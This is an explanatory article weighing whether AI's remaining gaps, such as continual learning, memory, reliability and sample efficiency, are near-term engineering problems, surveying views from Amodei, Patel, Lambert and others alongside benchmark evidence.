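# Whether AI's remaining gaps, such as continual learning and reliability, are near-term engineering problems

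## What current AI lacks, and what "near-term engineering problem" means

Large language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, as do agents, which carry out longer jobs with software tools. By late 2026 the best of these systems can solve research-level problems in mathematics. Yet they learn little from doing a job, lose most of one session when the next begins, fail unpredictably on long tasks, and need far more training data than a person does. Researchers disagree about whether a few more years of ordinary development will remove these weaknesses. The answer affects how soon AI might become AGI (AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at human level) or transformative AI (AI that changes the economy or the pace of science as much as the industrial revolution did).

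Suppose an accountant uses an AI assistant to prepare expense reports. On Monday it files a client dinner under "entertainment". She explains that her firm books client dinners as business development, and it gets the next six right. On Tuesday she opens a new session, and it files the first client dinner under "entertainment" again. A junior colleague who forgot the correction every morning for a month would soon lose the job, but this is normal behaviour for the assistant because of how developers build and run these systems.

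### Where a language model can hold information

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer's software gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or word fragment (a token), measures the error, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a vast body of text. Later stages adjust the same weights using example answers, human ratings, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The developer then fixes the weights and releases the result, which is called a frozen model. As a 2026 opinion column in Mint points out, the documents users give the model and the preferences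 they ask it to remember do not become part of it.

When the accountant types a message, the harness (the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions) combines its standing instructions, the conversation so far and her new message into one text. The model computes its reply from that text and from its weights. The amount of text it can take into account at one time is its context window. The weights hold what the model learned in training and are usually the same for every user, while the context window holds what has come up in this user's session.

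Monday's correction worked because it was in the model's context window. Using information in the window to do better is called in-context learning, and current models are often good at it. But the correction didn't change the model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that even praise for a good answer leaves a deployed model's weights as they were. On Tuesday the window was empty, so the model made the same mistake again.

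Many products now reduce this problem with external memory. The harness saves a note on Monday and pastes it into the context window on Tuesday. Transformer compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. A note would be enough for the client dinners, since one filing rule fits in a sentence, but it has to contain the right information, the software has to find it at the right moment, and the model has to apply it. The Mint column imagines a law firm whose model would learn from every correction a partner makes to an associate's draft. Those lessons are harder to put in a note, because much of what an associate learns from such corrections is judgement that nobody has written down.

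### Four gaps, and why they come apart

People often use "continual learning" as a name for everything the accountant's assistant lacks. At least four different things hide under it.

Continual learning proper, or learning on the job, means that a system keeps improving through experience over its whole working life without losing what it already knew. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that what a learner already knows should help it learn what comes next. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. According to the essay, language models are weakest at this cumulative part of continual learning.

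Long-term memory is the narrower ability to keep particular facts and events from one session to another. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the missing pieces of AGI, says that memory stores and retrieves experiences, while learning uses them to change how the system handles new situations. Its example of missing memory is a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. One could also imagine a robot that keeps a perfect watering log but never works out that too much water is killing the fern.

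Reliability is how often a system succeeds at a task it is able to do, across repeated attempts and varied conditions. An assistant that correctly prepares nine out of ten reports for an accountant can clearly do the task, but if its errors are unpredictable, the accountant still has to check every report.

Another gap is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example or unit of experience. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the human examples of learning to drive in a few dozen hours and learning how to do a new job. It also warns that the term is probably a crude label for a mix of different skills.

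Closing one of these gaps would leave the others open. An assistant whose developer updated its weights every night from the day's work would be learning on the job, but it might need ten thousand corrected expense reports to learn what the junior colleague learned from one remark. The definition of continual learning doesn't limit how much experience each improvement requires. An assistant with a complete record of every conversation could still misfile one dinner in twenty, because such errors can happen even when it knows the rule. A pocket calculator is extremely reliable but learns nothing. The Monday assistant was sample-efficient in a sense, since it learned the rule from a single correction, but it kept the rule only until the session closed.

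*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* also lists continual learning, data efficiency and reliability as separate items. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis named missing long-term memory and, separately, inconsistent performance. The gaps do interact. For example, a job supplies few examples of any one thing, so a system that needs thousands gains little from learning on the job. But a breakthrough in memory would not, on its own, be evidence that reliability is about to improve, and forecasts about "solving continual learning" often leave this out.

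### Two ways a changing network can fail

The most obvious way to let a model keep learning after release is to keep updating its weights, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, a problem researchers have understood for more than 35 years. The same weights serve many skills. Training on a new task changes them in whatever way reduces that task's error fastest, and unless the training data also includes the old tasks, nothing keeps the weights suited to them. The old skills can then collapse, sometimes abruptly. This is one reason developers normally mix their training data thoroughly instead of teaching one subject after another. Sources disagree about how badly forgetting affects today's very large models. Transformer reports that it is no less inevitable in them, while *What are the real problems of continual learning?* holds that size and pretraining have reduced it substantially.

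A network with loss of plasticity may keep its old skills, but long training has made it worse at learning new ones. This would be just as damaging for an assistant meant to improve over years, and harder to notice early on, because tests of its existing skills would look normal while each new skill took longer to acquire. Some researchers suspect that the effect is partly an artefact of experiments that switch abruptly between tasks, and that a network in a gradually changing environment would lose less plasticity. The section "Whether a model's weights can keep changing without damage" discusses whether the known remedies for either failure are good enough.

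### Three meanings of "solvable"

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts advances in AI into three sizes: "business-as-usual" research and engineering; standard breakthroughs, on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024; and paradigm shifts, on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the network design used in today's language models. With small changes, these categories describe three things a person might mean by calling a gap solvable.

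Developers can solve an engineering problem by putting more money, data and work into known methods. A research problem needs an idea that nobody has yet, but that developers could add to the present approach. Solving a fundamental problem means replacing that approach.

A gap is an engineering problem if its measured size shrinks as developers put more into methods they already have, with no sign of levelling off short of the target. If it doesn't meet that test, it is a research problem if the missing piece could be added to the existing model and training process without replacing the rest. OpenAI did this with its 2024 reasoning models, when it added a new kind of training and kept the pretrained Transformer. The problem is fundamental if the missing piece could not be added this way and one can identify the feature of the current approach that prevents it.

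Spatial reasoning counts as an engineering problem. Khoja and Hiscott report that scores on part of a benchmark called SPACE rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 70.8% for GPT-5 (August 2025), against a human average of 88.9%. They also treat false statements of fact as an engineering problem. GPT-5 answered more than 30% of questions wrong on a test called SimpleQA, while Anthropic's models were wrong far less often, which suggests that better methods were already in use elsewhere. They make an exception for continual learning, which they think needs a breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift. That makes it a research problem in the terms used here.

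The second question is about an invention that does not exist yet, so people have to answer it by judgement, and much of the disagreement is over those judgements. A gap can also persist because developers choose to leave it open. Gabe Goodhart, an architect of AI systems at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that developers rely on static weights to build trust, since a system that worked yesterday should work today, and that a model which changed differently for each user would raise security problems. Updating a large model separately for every customer is also expensive. The absence of continual learning from commercial products is therefore weak evidence that nobody knows how to do it.

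To call the gaps near-term engineering problems is to claim both that known methods are enough to close them and that this will take only a few years. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an engineering problem can take much longer if each improvement requires a lot of money or work. A research problem can also be solved within a year if someone finds the right idea.

### The memory score in *A Definition of AGI*

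The best-known attempt to measure the memory gap is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored 0 out of 10 on long-term memory storage, the only ability for which GPT-5 received no points.

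The memory tests closely resemble the accountant's case. In one, a user corrects the system's style, for instance by asking for the Oxford comma. After a week's worth of experience, the tester sets a writing task and checks whether the system follows the rule unprompted. In others, the system must give the gist of a 3,000-word story, or recall a list of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy, after 48 hours' worth of other activity. Every test takes place in a new session with external tools switched off.

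A zero was almost inevitable under those rules. Each new session starts with an empty context window, and the frozen weights do not change between sessions. If the ban on tools also covers saved notes, the model has nowhere else to store information. The two zeros show that commercial models in 2023 and 2025 shared a design that cannot store experience, but not how close anyone was to changing that design. *Continual Learning* therefore goes too far when it takes them to mean that there is no trend to extrapolate, and concludes that confident AGI timelines are an illusion.

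Hendrycks and colleagues were strict because developers often use very long context windows to make up for missing memory storage. The paper calls this workaround a "capability contortion." It uses a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

The equal weights drew criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. The original paper partly concedes this, warning that a system at 90% overall with a zero for memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also reports geometric means, which multiply scores together, so one very low score sharply lowers the result. For GPT-5's working memory, the ordinary average of the four sub-scores is 43.8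 out of 100, but the geometric mean is 1.9.

In August 2026, the project site of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In a note to a later cross-post of his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident that a model would reach a total score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 (50% likely) or 2030 (80% likely). He did not give a new memory score.

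AI systems can score highly on a different kind of test, which measures recall from long chat histories. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) presents an external memory system that scored 95.6% on one such benchmark, LongMemEval, by its developers' own measurement. The developers ran it with eight different language models, and accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 95.6%. They credit the memory software rather than any one model, which fits the picture of a frozen model reading good notes. Recall of this sort is well advanced, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence of improvement through practice.

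### The three positions

The near-term position is that known methods will close the gaps within a few years. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by Transformer, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026. The decade position is that the gaps need long research. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts AGI about ten years away, and Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees the laboratories' practice of training skills into models one by one as a sign that no human-like learner is close. The replacement position is that frozen language models cannot close the gaps. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* presents one of the strongest versions of this position, claiming that such models have made no progress on any of the problems it lists.

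## The case that the gaps will close within a few years

The best-known holders of the near-term position work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In an interview that premiered on 30 July 2025 (The Singju Post, 2025), the host told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model which never learns after release seemed to have a glaring weakness. Amodei replied that continual learning may well be "not as difficult as it seems". He said reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but reinforcement learning and letting the model write down its working had turned out to be enough. He expected scale and "a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve continual learning too. He claimed "maybe some evidence" for this but didn't describe it.

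His colleague Sholto Douglas gave 2026 as the date, in a forecast quoted in Transformer and checked in the section "How earlier claims about AI's limits turned out".

Amodei, a prominent optimist whose company sells AI, gave his own estimates in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He saw "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two. Patel asked when an AI would match a human video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes. Amodei guessed one to three years but called this a 50/50 hunch. He was much more confident that it would happen within ten years, putting the chance at 95% or more.

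### The argument in six premises

No single optimist sets out the whole argument. Put together from their statements, it runs as follows:

1. Obstacles that looked fundamental, such as reasoning, have given way to more computing power plus a modest new idea.
2. Models already learn well inside the context window, so longer windows and better notes can do much of the work of changing the weights.
3. Training on enough different tasks teaches a model to handle new ones, as training on enough different text did before.
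4. Developers release a retrained model every few months, which is already a slow form of learning.
5. Companies now direct money, talent and AI assistance at the gaps that remain.
6. An AI worker needs the results of human learning, and it doesn't matter whether it gets them in the human way.

The conclusion is that the gaps will close within a few years, or at least stop getting in the way.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical. Premise 4 is partly empirical, because the release schedule is a fact, but whether it counts as learning depends on what one wants from a learner. Premise 6 is a judgement, and the argument depends heavily on it because it allows a workaround to count as a solution. The gap in reasoning did close quickly, as premise 1 says, but one success picked out afterwards is weak evidence about the next problem, so most of the support has to come from premises 2 to 5.

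### Longer contexts and better notes

Amodei describes in-context learning as a weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. A model can hold about a million words in its context window, which would take him days or weeks to read. His main example is programming, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while Claude reads the code into its context window and starts work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what a worker needs to know, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. For example, no one writes down everything a video editor has noticed about an audience.

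Amodei sees no scientific obstacle to a context window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. The developer has to train the model on texts that long and fit the intermediate results it keeps for every token in the chips' memory. Amodei calls both engineering problems. The trend is less clear than he suggests. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts growth in context length at 30 times a year, with models also getting much better at using the extra room. Patel pointed out that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but have stayed in the same range since, and that users report worse answers when the window is very full. Both accounts may be partly right. Several companies offered one to two million tokens by early 2026, according to Transformer, but Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take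 two million. A 100-million-word window would be more than fifty times longer than that.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay of February 2026, explains how notes could make up the difference without a theoretical breakthrough. When the model finishes a task, it writes a few short memories, such as "this company prefers German", which stay in its context window permanently. It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and learned, and saves this to disk for later sessions to search. In the accountant's case, the rule about client dinners would be a memory, and the history of her firm's odd cases would be documentation.

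The essay gives an example with invented numbers. A model has a context window of a million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it needs to add only 1,000 tokens a day in total, which is still a lot to memorise, the space lasts well over a year.

Products already work roughly like this, though not very well. According to the essay, this is because good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what information a fresh copy of itself will lack and predict how that copy will react to the note. Reading notes is hard too, and some models keep bringing up a saved fact when it's irrelevant.

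Both skills look trainable. The essay proposes that a model do a task and write notes, and that a fresh copy then attempt further tasks with those notes in its context window. RL rewards the combined performance, minus a small penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks resemble the first, but about a tenth are quite different, so that the model also learns when to ignore the notes. The proposal is an untested sketch, but researchers have trained models to manage their own context in a related way. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a January 2026 essay, describes a method called Context-Folding, in which an agent splits off a subtask and replaces it with a short summary once it is done. The agent then needs about a tenth as much active context.

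### Training that teaches models how to learn

Amodei begins his case for broad training with the history of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. GPT-1 learned from a small, narrow collection of fiction and did badly on other kinds of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages from across the web, and general abilities started to appear. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, a model could continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it had never seen. Amodei thinks RL is developing in the same way. It began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. He reports that scores on a wide range of these tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time raises scores by about the same amount.

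Patel finds this hard to reconcile with what companies pay for. Whole businesses build practice environments that teach models to use a single product, such as Slack, a practice Patel had already criticised in December 2025. Amodei answered that developers want variety in the environments so that the model generalises to things they left out, rather than to cover every skill. He says this already happens to a substantial degree, even from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. But his one fundamental doubt about the ten-year forecast concerns tasks without checkable answers, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

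*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger Zvi, collects several replies to Patel, including one from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regards these as differences of degree that are shrinking. He is not especially bullish, since he put his median date for drastic change around 2032.

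Models may also lack the skill of learning because their training data rarely shows it. A reader of the "overhang" essay points out that books and PDFs contain few records of someone failing, getting feedback and improving. Better data or RL that rewards improvement might fix that, although the same reader warns that RL is expensive and that good open-ended practice environments hardly exist.

Amodei concedes that models are less sample-efficient than humans, since they train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any person sees. He calls the difference a genuine puzzle but thinks it probably doesn't matter. A network starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, so he treats pretraining as partly a substitute for evolution. On this view, it is fairer to compare a person learning with a trained model learning in context. Samuel Knoche makes a similar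 point about driving, which people learn quickly, but only after two decades of "pretraining".

On reliability, the optimists mostly point to rising test scores. Amodei says that models went from about 15% to 65–70% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, in a year and a quarter. That is fast progress, but an average score doesn't show whether a model that succeeds at a task today will succeed at it again tomorrow. Amodei himself says that computer use still has to become reliable enough to deploy.

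### Retraining as slow learning

Notes store information but don't make the model more capable. In the "prosaic" scheme, greater capability comes from the next release. When the memories fill up after 50 days, a new version takes over the notes, compresses them, and has a better grasp of everything else. The essay argues that shortening this interval to a day or an hour would be functionally the same as continual learning. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo helped write, has a similar middle stage. Developers add a round of training every week and then every day, increasingly on data from real work, until a more elegant method replaces this one.

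*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* distinguishes continual learning from repeated midtraining. It argues that a company that gathers successful coding sessions and trains each monthly release on them might produce a very powerful coding agent, but wouldn't have achieved continual learning.

Monthly retraining could make the accountant's assistant better at expense reports in general, but it would pick up her own firm's habits only if the firm let the developer train on its records. One reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* observes that many businesses would refuse. The author replies that private lessons can stay in the notes, which never reach the developer. That addresses the privacy concern, but the notes then have to contain everything specific to the firm.

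### Money, talent and AI assistance

Until recently, the large developers put much less visible effort into continual learning than into reasoning. Amodei now says Anthropic is working on it and assumes that others are too. Start-ups have also formed around it, including Engram, whose founders say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that their models are "always training". The abstract of a conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), suggests that the extra attention may soon lead to widely deployed agents that learn continually. The problem may still be hard, but this shift makes the slow progress of earlier decades, when the work was mostly academic and small in scale, a poor guide to the next few years.

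Once developers know an idea works, turning it into a product can be quick. Zvi estimates that OpenAI's first reasoning model took about two years to go from idea to product, but only about four months once the developers knew the idea worked.

AI assistance could also shorten the search for the idea. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel's date for the same milestone was 2032. Kokotajlo agreed with Patel about most of the obstacles, but he expected AI to automate most AI research first, so an advance that would normally have come in 2032 would arrive years earlier.

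The speed-up has to become much larger for this to work. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models made Anthropic's overall progress 15% to 20% faster, up from perhaps 5% six months before. A constant gain of that size would shorten ten years of research to eight or nine. Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that the benefit inside Anthropic is unmistakable and growing. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

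### Whether the weights have to change

The optimists disagree about how the gaps will close. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, sees no need for a model's weights to change. His *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* answers Patel's complaint that a model, unlike an employee, doesn't get better with feedback. Lambert thinks AI developers needn't reproduce human learning, just as aircraft designers didn't keep trying to build a better bird. He argues that language model systems will learn continually through more context, more computing power and better tools.

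In the comments on his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert adds that in-context learning makes weight updates unnecessary, at least as far as behaviour goes. He concedes to his critics that the "bitter lesson" counts against a hand-built memory system, at least in the long run. This is the AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat hand-built ones. Lambert defends his position on practical grounds, saying that Patel's learner would be a better AI but would be little help if it took twenty years.

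*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the milder claim that notes and long contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and that weight updates will probably come later anyway. The "overhang" essay expresses more doubt that notes are enough. Its author suspects that in-context learning only recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. The "overhang" is the unused potential in today's systems, which have no way to transfer what they learn in the context window into the weights. If someone builds one, capabilities could jump.

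The essay's evidence that the path may be close comes from two designs by Google researchers. Titans adds a small memory network that changes its own weights as it reads, and changes them more when the text is surprising. Hope has a chain of blocks that update at different speeds, so that fast ones pick up new information and slow ones preserve it. In one experiment, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model forgot the first language when it learned the second. With three levels of updating memory, it did nearly as well as when it had learned only one language.

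These systems are small. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Separate weights for each customer would also still be expensive.

Amodei backs both routes, and the optimists need only one of them to work. But each camp gives reasons to doubt the other's route. *Prosaic Continual Learning* avoids weight updates because today they either cause catastrophic forgetting or have too little data to work with, while the "overhang" essay argues for weight updates because notes may never produce a new concept.

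### Whether the workarounds add up to a learner

The accountant's assistant could have an enormous context window, excellent notes, and a better model every two months and still fail to grow into the job as the junior colleague does, because all three workarounds may lack the same thing.

Patel's experience of co-writing essays with a model shows what that might be. After he has rewritten a few of the model's paragraphs, its suggestions start to fit his style. The model has learned something from the corrections in its window that, like the unwritten judgement of the law firm's partners, is hard to put into a note. It is also missing from the data for the developer's next training run. None of the workarounds captures lessons that are both unspoken and specific to one workplace. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next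 student written instructions.

A second version of the objection is that learning from context is too shallow. One reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window, but argues that it can't learn to play like the best humans that way. On this view, consulting notes is like searching the web, in that the model looks things up but never builds a new skill. *Why we need continual learning*, from the venture capital firm a16z, adds genuine discovery and contests with an adversary to the cases where context may fall short.

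Zvi, one of the optimists, has a good answer to the point about style, which is to save the examples themselves instead of a description of them. If four corrected paragraphs taught the model Patel's style on Monday, a user can put the same paragraphs in the context window on Tuesday. He also thinks the saxophone comparison understates what the method can do, since a developer can send in the same student any number of times, provide millions of words of material, and let the student build tools.

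Their answer on depth is more speculative. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that people have to move skills into long-term memory because they can keep only about ten things in mind at once, and that a system that can hold a million might not need to. It predicts that if a model wrote down the reasons for its mistakes at an unfamiliar game, each fresh copy that read the notes would play better than the last. This is plausible for the first few rounds, but nobody in the exchange shows that the gains would continue up to expert level. The section "Whether current systems improve with practice" covers the relevant experiments.

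Optimists who doubt that notes can go that far can still look to weight updates, either through designs like Hope or through ordinary fine-tuning, which means extra training on a narrow set of examples. Another reader of the essay imagines doing this in layers, with a general model specialised first for law, then for one country's law, then for a single firm and its departments. Amodei's fallback argument is that even if gaps remain, existing methods would get most of the way without continual learning. He may be right, but this gives no reason to expect continual learning soon.

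## The case that the gaps need a decade of research

A middle group expects the gaps to close, but only after researchers find ideas they don't yet have. Its best-known advocate is Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who questioned Amodei. He isn't an AI researcher, as he readily says, and his argument comes from trying to get language models to do useful work. By November 2026 he had moved his forecast much earlier while keeping most of his diagnosis, so the argument and the dates need to be considered separately.

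### Why feedback does not accumulate

By June 2025, Patel (2025) had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. He asked models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post, and draft essays with him. These tasks are short, self-contained and text-based, so they should suit a language model. He was impressed by the results, which he rated five out of ten, but the models didn't improve from there as a person would.

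Patel thinks employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise. His video editors became very good by noticing what the audience liked and what excited him, and nobody had to design exercises for them. A user can't teach a model this way. Patel found that repeatedly rewriting a model's standing instructions produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in people.

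He makes the same point by comparing this to learning the saxophone. A child learns the instrument by blowing, listening to the sound and adjusting. If each student had to leave after one mistake, the written instructions for the next student might become excellent, but nobody would get the practice.

The saxophone analogy shows that some skills can't be passed on through written notes, but it is less clear how much office work depends on such skills. A language model also starts with much of the relevant skill, so for some jobs a fairer comparison might be an experienced saxophonist reading notes about a new band.

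Patel gives a more direct example from programming. When a session gets long, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code replaces the history with a summary to free space in its context window. Afterwards it often undoes an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel expects summaries to fail more often in jobs that leave less of a written record.

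Patel also considered a model that turns a user's feedback into practice problems and trains itself on them. He thought this sounded very hard and might not work across different kinds of tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, whose general reply appears in the previous section, commented that ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL would probably handle the podcast jobs, but that no one had made this into an easy-to-use feature. He added that in most useful work, failure to learn on the job wasn't the main obstacle. At the time, agents couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a task, usually because they got confused. If Greenblatt was right, Patel had found a real gap but generalised too far from his own work.

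### The bets on 2028 and 2032

Patel gave two dates he would bet on at even odds. The first was 2028, for an AI that does his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and send the form to the tax authority. Sholto Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken had told him to expect an agent like this by the end of 2026.

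Patel chose a later date for three reasons. An agent might have to work for two hours before the training software could tell whether it had succeeded, so every practice attempt uses a lot of computing time. No collection of recorded computer use was comparable to the text on the web. And even ideas that look simple afterwards take a long time to get working, as the two years before OpenAI's first reasoning model had shown.

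Patel's second date, 2032, was for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He later asked Amodei about one such job, video editing. Patel saw no obvious way to add this ability to existing models. He chose 2032 because seven years is a long time in AI, and GPT-1 had only just come out seven years before his forecast. The date is a rough guess about how long an unknown idea will take to arrive, and Patel said his probability distributions were "super wide".

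The second bet had large economic consequences. Bricken had argued that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear in that case. But he expected the value of AI to jump suddenly if models could learn as humans do, because copies of one model could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned.

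The computing power used to train the leading models had grown more than fourfold a year, which he thought could not continue past 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and he expected the yearly chance of reaching AGI to fall. On this view, if the problem isn't solved by the early 2030s, solving it could take much longer than a decade.

### What the market for training environments implies

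In December 2025 Patel added that AI companies' spending on RL environments seems pointless if they expect models to learn as humans do soon. These environments are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task, such as building a financial model in Excel, and software checks the result. A model that learned on the job could pick up Excel at work, as a new employee does, without this training. If models won't soon be able to do that, Patel argued, AGI isn't close.

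The effort is large and specific. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes job listings at the data suppliers Mercor and Surge for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic legal papers for company mergers. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes in the December essay, compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' rules directly into software. Now the specialists supply worked examples, and training copies their behaviour into the model.

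Patel accepts that, for common tools such as web browsers, teaching a skill once for every customer costs less than having each copy of a model learn it at work. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is particular to one workplace. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that the laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and that its next small task would need another custom model, whereas a human assistant can learn all of these tasks from a few remarks.

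Another answer is that the environments will produce an automated AI researcher, which will then invent the missing learning method. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible", because a system without a child's basic ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people had struggled with for most of a century. He also pointed out that an AI researcher doesn't need to practise making a consultant's PowerPoint slides.

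The spending is good evidence that no company has a human-like learner now, but weak evidence that none will have one by 2028. Zvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, argues that companies spend this way because RL and more data clearly work, while learning on the fly doesn't. A company that expected a human-like learner in two years would still want a better product to sell this year.

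### Whether practice on many tasks teaches learning itself

Amodei's reply is stronger. He argues that varied environments teach models to handle tasks they never practised. Patel disputes this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), but first adds an economic point in its favour. The developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it matters little how much training data a model needs if it learns quickly within each session.

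Patel's main evidence that the training doesn't carry over so well is slow progress in computer use. Software can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, yet models have improved much faster at coding. He thinks fast progress also requires a task to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in identical copies of a situation. A developer can give each of a thousand agents its own copy of a software project, but can't have them all practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them.

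Developers can get around this by building replicas of Gmail or Slack, and Patel expects better coding models to make the replicas much cheaper. But no one can build a faithful replica of an election campaign, a court case or a new company. The result may take years, and the developer can't rerun events a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. In such fields a model has to learn from a small amount of experience that never repeats, and current training methods are bad at that.

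Patel also cites Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. He takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't carry over well to long tasks, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, since Amodei was explaining why answers get worse as the context grows, which is a narrower problem.

How far this training generalises is an open empirical question, as Patel acknowledges. Zvi mostly sides with Amodei, saying that models often do well on tasks they weren't trained on, although less well than on those they were. That would be enough for a capable assistant in many jobs, but not yet for Patel's video editor, who has to keep improving for months at work that no training environment covers.

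### How Patel's forecast changed

In December 2025 Patel still thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, a range that includes his 2032 date. He expected AI companies to probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He thought this would be progress, but that the ability would keep improving gradually for years, as in-context learning had after GPT-3.

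His June 2026 essay sketched a much faster path. He suggested that by the end of 2027, an agent might work beside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or down. If it got a thumbs up, the developer would distil what it had learned into the underlying model's weights. He presented this as what continual learning might look like and didn't say how likely it was.

Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) describes the consequences of continual learning but gives no date for the breakthrough. Safety checks before release would be pointless if a model changed every day, so he prefers monthly or quarterly inspections. Researchers would need ways to keep a model well behaved while its weights change, and AI systems with different experiences would become less alike. The company with the best model would learn the most from its users, which would push developers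 to release their models sooner.

The other predictions are commercial. A customer who changed supplier would lose a model that had learned their business, so developers could charge more. Developers might also subsidise customers who let them train on their sessions, and withhold their best models from those who don't. Large organisations would get personal weights more cheaply, because the hardware runs efficiently only when thousands of requests share one set of weights. Patel estimates that serving a single user with a personal set might use computing power more than a hundred times less efficiently.

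Some of this conflicts with what he wrote the previous December. He then expected rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly, and he expected each additional thousand working copies to teach the model less than the thousand before. By August he expected continual learning to increase the leader's advantage. Both could be true if early versions are easy to copy and later ones depend on accumulated experience, but he doesn't explain the change.

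Patel (2026) moved his dates much earlier on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expects superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. An AI that matched the best video editors would presumably have to learn on the job as they do, so the new forecast implies that his 2032 date was too late.

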